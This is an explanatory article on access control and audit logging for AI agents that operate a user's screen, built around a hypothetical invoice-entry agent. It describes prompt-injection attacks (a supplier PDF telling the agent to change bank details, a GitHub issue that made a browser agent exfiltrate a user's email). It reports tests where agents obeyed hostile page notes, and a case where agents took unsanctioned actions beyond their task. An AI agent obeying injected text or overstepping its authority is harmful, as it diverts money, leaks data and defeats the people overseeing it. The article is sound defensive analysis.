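# Permissions and audit logs for AI agents that act through a user's screen instead of an API

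## How an API gateway controls and records access

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or filing an expense claim, and other programs carry them out. Agents reach an organisation's systems mainly in two ways. They can send structured requests through an application programming interface (API), as other programs have long done, or they can work through the screen much as an employee does, reading pages and windows and operating them with a simulated mouse and keyboard. The permissions and logs that organisations use to control software were developed largely around APIs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, warns that agents working through the screen bypass those controls (South, 2025).

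### One request, from token to log row

An API is a set of operations that one program offers to others. Each operation has an address, called an endpoint, and a fixed format for requests and replies. Many organisations put their APIs behind an API gateway, a server that checks, limits and logs each incoming request. According to *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the gateway matches each request to an endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy, and passes the request to the service that carries it out.

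A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through a web portal. After a manager approves each invoice, an AI agent enters it through the portal's API. The agent holds a scoped token for the API, which is a short signed message that permits it only to create invoices.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | portal-login | The server that issued and signed the token |
| Client | invoice-agent | The software making the request |
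| Subject | svc-invoices | The account the software works under |
| Audience | payments-api | The only server that should accept the token |
| Scope | invoices:create | The only operation the token permits |
| Issued | 1 December 2026, 09:00 | Start of validity |
| Expires | 1 December 2026, 10:00 | End of validity |

At 09:14 the agent sends a request to create an invoice for €1,840 from supplier 4471, with the token attached. The gateway first applies general filters against floods of traffic and known attack patterns. Then comes authentication, which establishes who is calling. The gateway verifies the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had edited the token, and checks that the hour has not run out. Chandramouli and Butcher hold that every API request involves at least two identities, the calling software and the user behind it. Where no person stands behind the request,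 a service account such as svc-invoices fills the user's place. (A token can also name a person and an agent together.)

The gateway next checks whether the caller is authorized to perform the requested action. The endpoint requires the permission "invoices:create" and the token carries it, so the request proceeds. The gateway then validates the content, checking for instance that the request includes a supplier number and a positive amount. Chandramouli and Butcher insist on this order because error messages about content can leak information. If validation came first, an unauthorized caller could submit random invoice numbers and learn from the "duplicate" errors which ones exist.

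The gateway also counts requests, and the company has set the agent's limit at 60 a minute. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend setting a separate limit for each caller over a short period. Separate limits stop one busy program from using up a cap shared by everyone, and short periods let a program that exceeds its limit recover soon, rather than fail until the next day as it would under a daily limit. The agent's limit is a fairly weak safeguard against mistakes, because an agent stuck in a loop could still create 3,600 false invoices in an hour.

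The request has now passed every check, so the gateway forwards it to the payment service, which creates the invoice and replies. The gateway then writes a row in its log. The second row below records a different request, which the token does not cover.

| Time | Client | Account | Endpoint | Status | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | invoice-agent | svc-invoices | Create invoice | 201 Created | Allowed |
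| 09:31:52 | invoice-agent | svc-invoices | Change bank details, supplier 4471 | 403 Forbidden | Refused: scope missing |

Chandramouli and Butcher say the gateway's log should record at least a timestamp, a client ID, the status of the request and response, and the endpoint. They also want the gateway to report the outcome of each policy, so that the log includes refusals as well as successes. Refusals are arguably more useful, because the company can see from them that an agent assigned to enter invoices has tried to change a bank account, and which credential was involved. An administrator can then block that credential at once without interrupting the company's clerks.

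Neither row shows that the invoice was correct. A gateway can confirm that the agent had permission to create an invoice for €1,840 even if the manager had approved one for €1,480.

### What a scope can express

The token in the example follows OAuth, the standard way to give a program part of somebody's access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, defines OAuth's purpose as giving a program limited access to a protected resource, either on behalf of the resource's owner or on the program's own behalf.

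*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the Internet Engineering Task Force's security guidance, recommends that a token carry only the privileges needed for its use. The token should work at one server or a small set of servers and cover only certain actions on certain resources. The server that receives the token must check every request and refuse it if the token was meant for a different server, action or resource.

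The same guidance bans an older method in which a user gave a program a username and password, and the program exchanged them for a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues object that the password can then leak from more places, that users get used to typing it outside the proper login page, and that the method does not suit two-factor authentication. An agent that signs in to a website with an employee's password brings back part of this method.

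A scoped token can be only as narrow as the scopes that the API's developers have defined. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021) describes a scope field as a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings, and the developers decide what each string permits. Suppose the portal's developers had defined one scope, "payments:write", to cover invoices, approvals and bank details. The company could then not have issued a token for creating invoices only. Some APIs offer only broad scopes like this one.

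### Who decides and who enforces

The gateway can check a scope by reading the token. Other rules depend on facts that the token does not contain, such as whether supplier 4471 is still on the approved list. Many systems divide the work of checking these rules among several components. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* describes this division for attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which rules refer to properties of the caller, the resource and the circumstances. A policy information point supplies the facts, a policy decision point uses them and the rules to decide whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or stops it.

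Chandramouli and Butcher describe the gateway as the enforcement point. It extracts the credentials from the request, identifies the endpoint and the permission it requires, and queries a separate authorization service to check whether the user may perform that operation on that object. The company can then change a rule in one place, and every gateway that uses the service will apply the new version.

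Each check requires a call to the decision service, so fine-grained rules multiply the calls. If the gateway also checks whether the caller may see each field of a reply, a reply with five fields requires six checks, one for the request and five for the fields. Chandramouli and Butcher report that organisations typically reserve field-level checks for their highest-risk data.

A decision service can only control actions that an enforcement point submits to it. The enforcement point must also describe each action in the terms the rules use. Chandramouli and Butcher make this a precondition for any API policy, which needs nouns, such as a customer record, and verbs, such as "create". An API request supplies both, because the developers named the operation when they built the endpoint. Those names also make the log row above easy to read.

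Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), a system can admit a caller who has the right attributes without recording who the caller is. NIST's guide warns that accountability could be lost if nobody ties each request and decision to a specific user.

### A guard at every door

The reasoning behind API gateways predates modern APIs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which explain most of a gateway's purpose.

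Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued it primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because only the programs that held a misused privilege need auditing. The invoice agent's create-only token follows this rule.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from it that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that its designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by caching earlier decisions, since a cached approval can remain in use after the permission ends. That advice about caching is in some tension with modern gateway design, where Chandramouli and Butcher call caching policy decisions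 critical because there are so many to make.

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a guarded door. A gateway acts as a single guarded door, which makes its checks easy to supervise, but it works only if nothing important can get in another way. Chandramouli and Butcher describe several other ways in. An attacker already inside the network can call a service directly and skip the gateway's checks, and internal programs often do the same routinely. Forgotten APIs stay online after they are replaced, and developers build undocumented ones for testing. The remedies include an inventory of every API, services that accept traffic only from the gateway, a proof of inspection that the gateway attaches to each request, and smaller gateways placed beside each service.

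The supplier portal can also be reached through its web pages, which are designed for people to use. The login page establishes who the person is, and the application checks their role before accepting a change. NIST's guide describes a role as a predefined set of privileges that comes with a position, such as manager or analyst. The application therefore lets a clerk make any change the clerk's role allows, which covers much more than entering invoices.

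### How an agent operates a screen

A screen-operating agent is an AI agent that reads a display and sends clicks and keystrokes, in a browser or on a whole desktop. Researchers usually call this a "computer-use agent". *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to agents that use APIs or typed commands.

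Gong and colleagues describe work through the screen as a loop. The agent harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools, captures a screenshot or extracts a structured list of the page's elements, such as buttons and input fields. The model receives this and the task, then picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing "1840" in a box. The harness performs the action with simulated input, the display changes, and the harness captures it again. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. Entering an invoice takes one API request but might take a dozen rounds of the loop on the screen (open the form, choose the supplier, fill in each field, submit). Each round requires another run of the model, which makes the method slow.

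Organisations accept this because the screen is often the only way for an agent to use a system. Gong and colleagues point out that an agent that works through APIs can do only what the available APIs support. A lot of older software has no API at all. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, presents screen operation as a way to automate work in such systems. The feature covers websites and Windows desktop programs, and is meant to keep working when buttons move. One of Microsoft's sample tasks is close to the invented example. The agent opens an invoice PDF, copies the details into a web form in another tab and submits the form, with an explicit instruction that it need not ask for confirmation.

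An incomplete API can have the same result. Suppose the portal starts to require a scanned delivery note with every invoice, and its web form has a way to attach one but its API doesn't. The company's quickest solution is to let the agent fill in the form, signed in as the clerk who used to do it.

### Prompt injection

An agent that reads documents and web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in that content to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the page's content in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the invoice example, a fraudulent supplier might add small print to a PDF saying that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the agent must update it before entering the invoice.

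Gong and colleagues build their threat model around this kind of failure. They assume that the user, the harness and the application are honest, but that the model may produce untrustworthy output when it processes outside material. They consider training the model alone an impractical solution. Security engineers have an older name for the general pattern, the "confused deputy", which Chandramouli and Butcher define as a privileged entity that somebody less privileged tricks into using its authority for them.

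An agent's permissions limit what a successful injection can achieve. If an agent with the create-only token acts on the small print, the gateway refuses its request, as in the 09:31:52 entry in the log above, and the supplier's bank details stay the same. Injected text could still induce the agent to create an invoice that no manager approved, because the token permits creating invoices.

### What the clerk's login allows

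On the web pages, the agent would use the account of a clerk who handles most dealings with suppliers. The company has given the clerk a role that covers that work.

| Operation in the portal | Agent's API token | Clerk's login |
|---|---|---|
| Create an invoice | Yes, within 60 requests a minute | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes |
| Approve a payment | No | Yes |
| Export the supplier list | No | Yes |

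Changing a supplier's bank account diverts every later payment to that supplier until someone notices. Approving a payment releases money, so anyone using a login that can both enter an invoice and approve its payment can complete a fraud alone. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege guards against this by requiring two keys, held by different parties, for a sensitive act. Exporting the supplier list puts all of the company's suppliers into a single file that anyone can copy.

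The company might defend giving one clerk so much access. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that a computer need not enforce every rule, because outside mechanisms such as contracts can enforce some of them. The clerk has signed a contract, knows most of the suppliers by name, and would probably call a supplier before changing its bank account based on a line in a PDF.

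## What is lost when an agent works through a person's screen

The company installs the agent in the clerk's browser, and it starts entering approved invoices through the portal's web form. The task is the same as before. The argument that the company has nonetheless given up some control has four premises:

1. A gateway's permission checks protect only requests that pass through it under a scoped token.
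2. An agent's actions on the screen reach the application under the user's session, the logged-in state by which the application recognises a person.
3. The application decides what to allow by that person's role.
4. The application's log names that person.

If all four are true, the company can no longer narrow the agent's permissions to the task, set a rate limit for the agent alone, tell from the log whether the agent or the clerk made a change, or cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. It could do all of these things with the API.

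### From a click to a saved change

The agent still has its create-only API token, but the web form uses the clerk's session instead. When the clerk logs in, the portal gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request to that site. Clicking "Save" sends a request with that cookie, whether the clerk or the agent clicks. Hossen (2026) notes in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, an experimental study of browser agents, that such a request reaches the application with a valid session.

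How soon the agent gets a session depends on which browser it uses. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run as extensions in a person's own browser and can use every session already open there, which in the clerk's case probably includes email as well as the portal. Other agents start a fresh browser on the person's computer, or run on a remote machine, and begin logged out of everything. Once someone logs them in, the portal treats their actions as that person's. Some remote agents keep the login for later tasks, so a clerk who logged one in on Monday might find it still logged in to the portal on Thursday. If the company gave the agent its own portal account, the session would belong to the agent and much of the argument would no longer apply.

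The portal next checks what the session's owner may do. The owner is a clerk, and clerks may change bank details, so the portal accepts the change. The request doesn't mention the agent's task, so the portal can't detect that changing bank details falls outside it. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, writes in its documentation, *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)*, that developers can enforce fine-grained policies on an agent that uses an API, while an agent that operates the screen has broad access once it has signed in.

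Finally, the portal logs the agent's change under the clerk's username. South warns that logs also often record an agent's API calls as if the user had made them. But an API token can name both the person and the agent, while an ordinary session identifies only the person.

### Inherited access

The agent now has inherited access, meaning it can do anything the user's session allows, even if its task doesn't require it. Security researchers call this ambient authority. When the agent used the API to follow the small print in the fraudulent supplier's PDF, the gateway refused the request. In the clerk's session, the agent opens the supplier's page, types the new account number and clicks "Save", and the next payment goes to the fraudster.

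Suppose the company discovers this three weeks later. The log has the clerk's username next to the change, and the clerk says the agent must have made it. The company can't easily check this unless the agent harness kept its own record. The clerk could be blamed for the agent's error, or could commit fraud and blame the agent. Applications have also long treated clicks as evidence of what a person wants. South describes button clicks and form submissions in conventional software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. Once an agent does the clicking, a click on "Approve" no longer shows that the clerk agreed.

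Cutting off the agent is also harder. With the API, an administrator could block the agent's credential and leave the clerks working. When the agent works through the web pages, disabling the account that made the bad change also stops the clerk. The company can shut down the agent's software instead, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Shutting down the software may leave the session valid, so anyone who has copied the session cookie can keep using it. Revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

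An administrator can still log out the agent without logging out the clerk if the portal allows sessions to be ended one at a time and the agent has its own browser. However, an agent that holds the clerk's password could log straight back in.

The lost rate limit probably matters least. The portal may limit requests from its web pages, but a limit on the clerk's account counts the clerk's clicks and the agent's together, so the company can't tighten it for the agent without slowing down the clerk. But working through the screen is already slow. If an invoice takes a dozen rounds of the agent's loop at five seconds each, the agent can enter 60 invoices an hour, compared with the 3,600 that its API limit allowed. Running several browser windows at once would raise that figure. The change of bank account does far more harm than a false invoice, and no workable rate limit would prevent it because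 it takes only one request.

### The confused deputy

Inherited access becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence how the agent uses it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this problem, based on events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, collected statistics on the language features that customers used. Engineers gave it permission to save these statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

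Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence to write in the directory, with no way to indicate which it was using. The code that saved the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. Similarly, the invoice agent was just as likely to follow a PDF's small print when it worked through the API, but this became expensive only when the company gave it the clerk's session.

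Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a single reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for that file. For the invoice agent, the nearest equivalent would be a credential valid only for entering one particular invoice.

Hossen applies Hardy's analysis to agents in browsers. The user's session supplies the authority, the page the agent is reading specifies the target, and nothing checks that the authority was meant to be used on that target. Websites already defend against a related attack, in which a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a forged request to a different site. The standard defence is to verify that the request came from the site's own form, but an agent fills in that form, so its requests pass the check.

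*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent that works in a web browser. The user asked Operator to investigate an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Anyone can post an issue in a public project, and this one contained text aimed at the agent. The text led Operator to find the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was also logged in, and send it to a web domain the attacker controlled.

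Neither site had broken its own rules. GitHub displayed a public post, and Hacker News showed a logged-in user that user's own details. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading pages on another, but as Hossen observes, an agent that reads one site and then acts on the next becomes a channel between them. An agent with only a GitHub token could have read the same post but could not have accessed the user's Hacker News account.

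Hossen's experiments suggest that an agent may need little persuasion to act on a hostile note in a web page. In June 2026, Hossen tested agents built on two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, using purpose-built web pages. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a page containing a two-sentence note that presented approving an outside program's access to the user's account as a step in the task. In another, it had to complete some pending setup, and a note gave the address where the account's billing events should be sent. The agents granted the access or registered the address in all 73 runs that had no defence in place. They did neither in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the hostile one.

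That result shows that page text can steer these agents, but it is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed. Each scenario used a single, directly worded note in the main part of the page, and the test server required no login or second confirmation. A less direct note, in small print on a different version of the pages, worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs.

An agent can also become a confused deputy without touching a screen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment, because it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Working in a person's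 session makes this failure worse, because the agent's credential covers everything the person can do.

### What the portal still enforces

The portal still applies the clerk's role to the agent. If only administrators can create user accounts, the agent can't create one, and the portal will still reject an invoice with no supplier number. But the company has lost the narrower limits that would confine the agent to its task, so the size of the loss depends on how much more the role permits than the task requires. For a temporary worker whose account permits only entering invoices, the difference would be close to zero. This clerk's role also covers bank details, payment approvals and the supplier list.

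Meng and colleagues point out that an agent's clicks on a web page, if they change anything, end up as HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. The portal's web form may well send its requests through the same gateway, to the same payment service, as the API does. If so, the gateway would check, count and log the agent's request, but under the clerk's credentials. South's statement that screen-operating agents bypass all traditional API-based authorization controls is too strong for such a portal.

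| Route | Client | Account | Endpoint | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | invoice-agent | svc-invoices | Change bank details, supplier 4471 | Refused: scope missing |
| Web form | portal-web | The clerk's | Change bank details, supplier 4471 | Allowed |

The operation has a clear name whether the request comes through the API or the web form, which is why Meng and colleagues propose filtering an agent's requests at this level. But a request from the web form contains nothing the gateway can use to distinguish the agent from the clerk. Desktop software may give the company less information, since a program can save a change to a file on the same computer without sending any web request.

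### Why the clerk's access is different

An agent may be riskier than the clerk with the same access, even if the clerk has had it for years without a disaster. OpenAI's guide explains why by comparing three ways to process an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices unusual details and decides whether to ask somebody. Conventional software works much faster, but it follows rules its developers wrote in advance and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent also works at software speed, but it can interpret unfamiliar material and choose its own next step, and it may carry on where a person or conventional software would have stopped.

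An agent that takes a minute over each invoice isn't fast, but it can work all night and may repeat the same mistake on every invoice in the queue.

A better reason for concern is that agents are easier to manipulate than people, even if the difference is one of degree. Hossen notes that attackers already trick people into approving access for malicious programs, and fraudsters were sending clerks fake changes of bank details long before AI agents existed. But a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas the same short notes worked on Hossen's agents every time. Hossen also assumes the attacker knows which model and software the agent uses. Such an attacker could test different wordings on a copy of the agent until one worked, which isn't possible with a clerk.

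Judgement varies from model to model. In a further test, Hossen's task authorised access to the account Billing Workspace Archive, but the page was for approving access to a different account, Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and submitted nothing in all 8 of its runs. A better model might come closer to the clerk's standard of care, but the portal cannot require the use of a better model.

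The clerk also has a contract and a job to lose. This outside pressure made the clerk's broad access tolerable, but it does not act on the agent. OpenAI holds that responsibility for the outcome stays with the person or organisation that deployed the agent.

### Valid permission, wrong action

Even when an agent works through an API, it can misuse a permission that it validly holds. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, so the payment would go through. But renewing means signing a contract, which is outside the agent's task. OpenAI expects an employee to recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else, and conventional software to stop, but the agent may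 infer that the renewal supports its task.

The gateway would allow that payment under a scope as broad as "payments:write", so a company can't assume that its agent had least privilege before the agent moved to the screen. With an API, though, the company may be able to narrow the agent's permissions without changing anyone else's. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. If the agent shares the clerk's session, the company would have to impose the same limits on the clerk.

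Agents have overstepped in this way in real tests. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without leaving their sandbox. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It says they worked in virtual machines and doesn't mention control through a screen. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this kind of overstepping an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The invoice agent's change of bank details would also be an authority failure, because the clerk's session permits it.

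### Measuring the difference

OpenAI's guide defines three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with every enforced control in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can cause before someone or something else must make a separate decision.

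| Measure | API token | Clerk's session |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | One operation on one server | Everything the clerk's role allows in the portal, and any other site open in the same browser |
| Effective blast radius | False invoices, up to 60 a minute | False invoices, diverted payments and a copied supplier list |
| Maximum completed effect | A false invoice that awaits payment approval | Money in a fraudster's account |

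The company could limit what the agent can complete on its own by requiring a second employee to approve every payment. The agent could then no longer enter a false invoice and release the money itself. But it could still change a supplier's bank account, and the second employee might later approve a genuine invoice without noticing where the money was going. The company would need a separate check on bank details to prevent that.

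Approvals also do little to protect information once an agent has read or exported it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted path. Likewise, the company can't recall a copy of the exported supplier list once it has left its systems.

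Removing permissions from the clerk's role would limit both what the agent can reach and how much damage it could do, but the clerk needs those permissions for the rest of the job.

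## Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

The clerk needs broad permissions and the agent doesn't, so the company would like the portal to treat them as two parties. Identity standards already offer a way to do this for programs that use APIs, but it is much harder on a web page built to log in one person.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020, RFC 8693) defines two ways for one party to use another's rights. It is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for swapping one token for another. Under impersonation, the agent has all the user's rights within a defined context, and anyone receiving its requests there cannot tell it from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiver knows that it is acting for the user.

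To get either kind of token, the agent's software sends a token representing the clerk to the authorization server, which issues tokens. If the software also sends a token representing the agent, and the server's policy allows it, the server can issue a token that names both parties. Without the agent's token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. The clerk's token may also contain a "may_act" field listing who is allowed to act for the clerk, which the server can check before issuing a token.

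For the invoice agent, the two results might look like this:

| Field | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer ("iss") | portal-login | portal-login |
| Audience ("aud") | payments-api | payments-api |
| Subject ("sub") | clerk-07 | clerk-07 |
| Actor ("act") | Absent | invoice-agent |
| Scope ("scope") | invoices:create | invoices:create |
| Expires ("exp") | 10:00 | 10:00 |

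The first token authorizes clerk-07 to create invoices until 10:00, so a payment service that receives it will log the invoice as the clerk's. The second identifies invoice-agent as creating the invoice for clerk-07, so the service can log both names, block the agent without blocking the clerk, or apply a rule to the agent alone, such as a lower limit on amounts.

The scope is the same in both columns. Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be limited in scope or time, or to a single use, so impersonation need not mean unlimited access. The clerk's browser session is an unusually broad case of impersonation. A narrow impersonation token would have prevented the change to the supplier's bank account, although the log would have recorded the attempt under the clerk's name. A delegation token with the scope "payments:write" would have let the change through, but the log would have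 shown that the agent made it.

The "act" field identifies the actor but not the task, so the payment service still can't tell whether the clerk wanted this particular invoice paid. If one agent hands work to another, the token can list the earlier agents in the "act" field for the record, but Jones and colleagues forbid the receiver to use those earlier names in deciding what to allow. The exchange is a one-time event, so cancelling the clerk's original token does not automatically cancel the token that the agent got in return.

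### Credentials for a single task

A delegation token can still last too long or grant too much access. In August 2026, OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare each proposed tying credentials to a single task.

In OpenAI's scheme, giving an agent a job creates a task token tied to the person who started the job and to the harness, the software that runs the agent. The token can specify the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each meant for one resource and one action, so the company can refuse an excessive request before any usable credential exists.

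Cloudflare's version is more detailed. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a credential that encodes "agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T" and expires by the time the task ends. The credential uses the "act" field from RFC 8693. A person writes a template for each type of task. On each run, the agent can do only what the template, the user's authority and its own authority all allow, and it cannot widen that limit. The clerk is allowed to change bank details, but a template for entering invoices would not include that, so the agent's credential wouldn't either.

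Silverlock also proposes a way to make stolen tokens useless. The harness holds a secret key that the model never sees, and every request must include a fresh proof made with that key. The proof covers the type of request and its address but not its contents, so the same proof would be valid for an invoice of €1,840 or €18,400. Silverlock would therefore have the harness finalize the whole request, get it checked, and send it unchanged.

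The agent's permissions can also shrink while it works. In Silverlock's worked example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary. Once it has collected the report, it can no longer contact the processor's support desk. When it then encounters an instruction planted in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case, the harness blocks the action. The example illustrates a design and isn't a test result.

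South suggests another limit, a credential that works a fixed number of times. If managers approved 40 invoices this morning, giving the invoice agent a credential good for 40 invoices would limit the damage from a runaway loop far more than a cap of 60 a minute. To prevent a wrong amount on any of the 40, the credential would also have to specify the invoice and the amount.

Agents that serve several people remain a problem. If two clerks with different permissions share an agent, it might answer one of them using records that only the other is allowed to see. Restricting the agent to the permissions both clerks have would prevent this but make it somewhat less useful. Silverlock does not claim that anyone can build a full solution today.

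### Standards still in draft

No finished standard specifies how to identify an AI agent across different companies' systems. OpenAI's guide refers readers to NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and to a NIST summary of public responses on agent security. It also cites *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman and colleagues, which it labels an individual IETF draft. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Silverlock cites another draft protocol, AAuth, which would give each running copy of an agent its own identity. AAuth had reached draft 09 in July 2026.

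McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications supply pieces, such as the "act" field in RFC 8693, but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different types of token or to classify types of actor. One vendor might put the name of an AI product in the field, and another the identifier of a single run. Both tokens would be valid, but an administrator who blocked the product name would stop every customer's agent, while blocking the run identifier would stop only one job.

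South warned in 2025 that vendors were building separate agent identity systems that worked poorly together. A company can avoid much of this problem by keeping agents within its own systems, where one identity provider issues all the tokens. If another firm runs the supplier portal, the portal is outside those systems.

### A login form has room for one name

An agent can't use any of these tokens on the portal's login page, because the form accepts only a username and password. The cookie it returns identifies one account, not the two parties named in a token.

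Single sign-on, in which employees log in to many applications through their employer's identity provider, doesn't necessarily fix this. The identity provider might have a record that an agent is involved, but an ordinary portal will still create a session for only one person. The portal's developers could record both the user and the agent in the session and check the agent's permissions on every page. But developers willing to do that much work could probably add delivery notes to the API instead, so that the agent wouldn't need the screen.

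South describes a partial remedy for older systems, in which a gateway accepts a modern token naming the agent and exchanges it for the credential the old system requires. The gateway can then check the agent's permissions and log both the user and the agent. The old system still receives only its usual credential, so its own records don't improve. The agent must also send its requests to the gateway in a form the gateway can interpret.

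### An account for the agent

The company could instead create a portal account called invoice-agent, with a role that only permits entering invoices. The portal would then block the agent from changing bank details, its log would show the agent's name, and an administrator could disable the account without affecting the clerk. This recovers most of what the company lost when it moved the agent to the screen, using features that many business applications already have. It is probably the company's best short-term option.

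It works only if the portal offers a narrow enough role. If the only choices are "clerk" and "manager", the agent's account can do everything the clerk's can. The company also has to repeat the exercise in every application the agent uses, and each new account has a password and perhaps a second login step that someone must look after. South describes experimental work to extend SCIM, a protocol that creates and removes employees' accounts automatically, so that it would cover agents too. (A separate Windows account for the agent is a different measure, since it has no effect on permissions inside the portal.)

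An agent with its own account acts on its own behalf, rather than impersonating the clerk or acting under delegation as RFC 8693 defines those terms. The portal's log therefore records the agent but not the person who gave it the work. If three clerks use the same agent, the company needs another record to show which of them started a job.

Companies have already used scripts to operate software through its screens, a practice called robotic process automation (RPA). Some RPA robots run in an employee's session, but those that work unattended usually log in with their own accounts. In 2019 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to manage the identities of RPA tools and AI so that each could be distinguished and audited.

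Separate accounts made it easier to tell robots from people, but they did not limit the robots' permissions. A company that pays for each robot has a reason to use one for several processes, and that robot's account collects the permissions for all of them. The same robot may then be able to enter invoices and release payments, tasks the company would split between two employees. Because a robot has no line manager and doesn't resign, nobody may notice the combined permissions, and the account can outlast the process it was created for. RPA teams came to treat robot accounts much like administrators' accounts, with a responsible owner, regular reviews and passwords in a vault.

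Surplus permissions are more dangerous in an agent's account than in an RPA robot's. The robot uses only the permissions its script calls for, unless someone steals its password or rewrites the script. But a sentence in a supplier's PDF may be enough to make an agent use a forgotten permission.

### Whose password the agent uses

Commercial products still make it easy to let an agent use a person's access. In the preview version of screen operation in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent (the maker) chooses whose credentials it uses to sign in to its machine. By default, the agent uses the maker's credentials, which Microsoft considers suitable for agents that work without a user present. The agent can instead use the credentials of whoever is using it, but then each user must have access to the machine.

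Microsoft warns that, under the default setting, anyone who uses a shared agent can act with its original author's access on the machine the agent uses. Suppose a finance manager builds the invoice agent and shares it with a temporary worker. The worker could ask it to open any file or program on the machine that the manager can open, including a portal window where the manager is still logged in. Sharing the agent is enough to create a confused deputy, even without a fraudulent PDF.

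Choosing the end user's credentials closes that gap, but the agent then impersonates the user instead of the maker. Microsoft separately advises using a dedicated machine and an account with only the permissions the agent needs. If the maker follows this advice and supplies that account's credentials, the agent in effect has its own identity, at least on the machine.

Website passwords are set separately. The maker can store them encrypted in Microsoft's Power Platform or in Azure Key Vault, a secrets storage service, and the software uses them when a login prompt appears on a site the maker has listed. OpenAI likewise recommends credential managers that keep secrets out of the agent's context window, the text that the model reads, so that injected instructions cannot make the model reveal them. An administrator can also remove a password from the vault, which makes it harder for a stopped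 agent to log back in.

A vault protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do after logging in. For example, the fraudulent supplier used its small print to request only a change that the clerk's session allowed, not the clerk's password. Microsoft also warns that password fields might not work in Java programs or in Citrix and other virtualized environments. Old business software often runs in these settings, so Microsoft's feature may be unavailable where a company most needs an agent to work through the screen.

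### Signing the agent's requests

An agent could keep using the clerk's session and identify itself separately. Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal that South described in 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to each web request an agent sends. A website that checks the signature can tell which agent platform sent the request, whatever network address it came from. South names Cloudflare, Vercel (a web hosting company) and Browserbase (which runs browsers for agents) among those working on the proposal.

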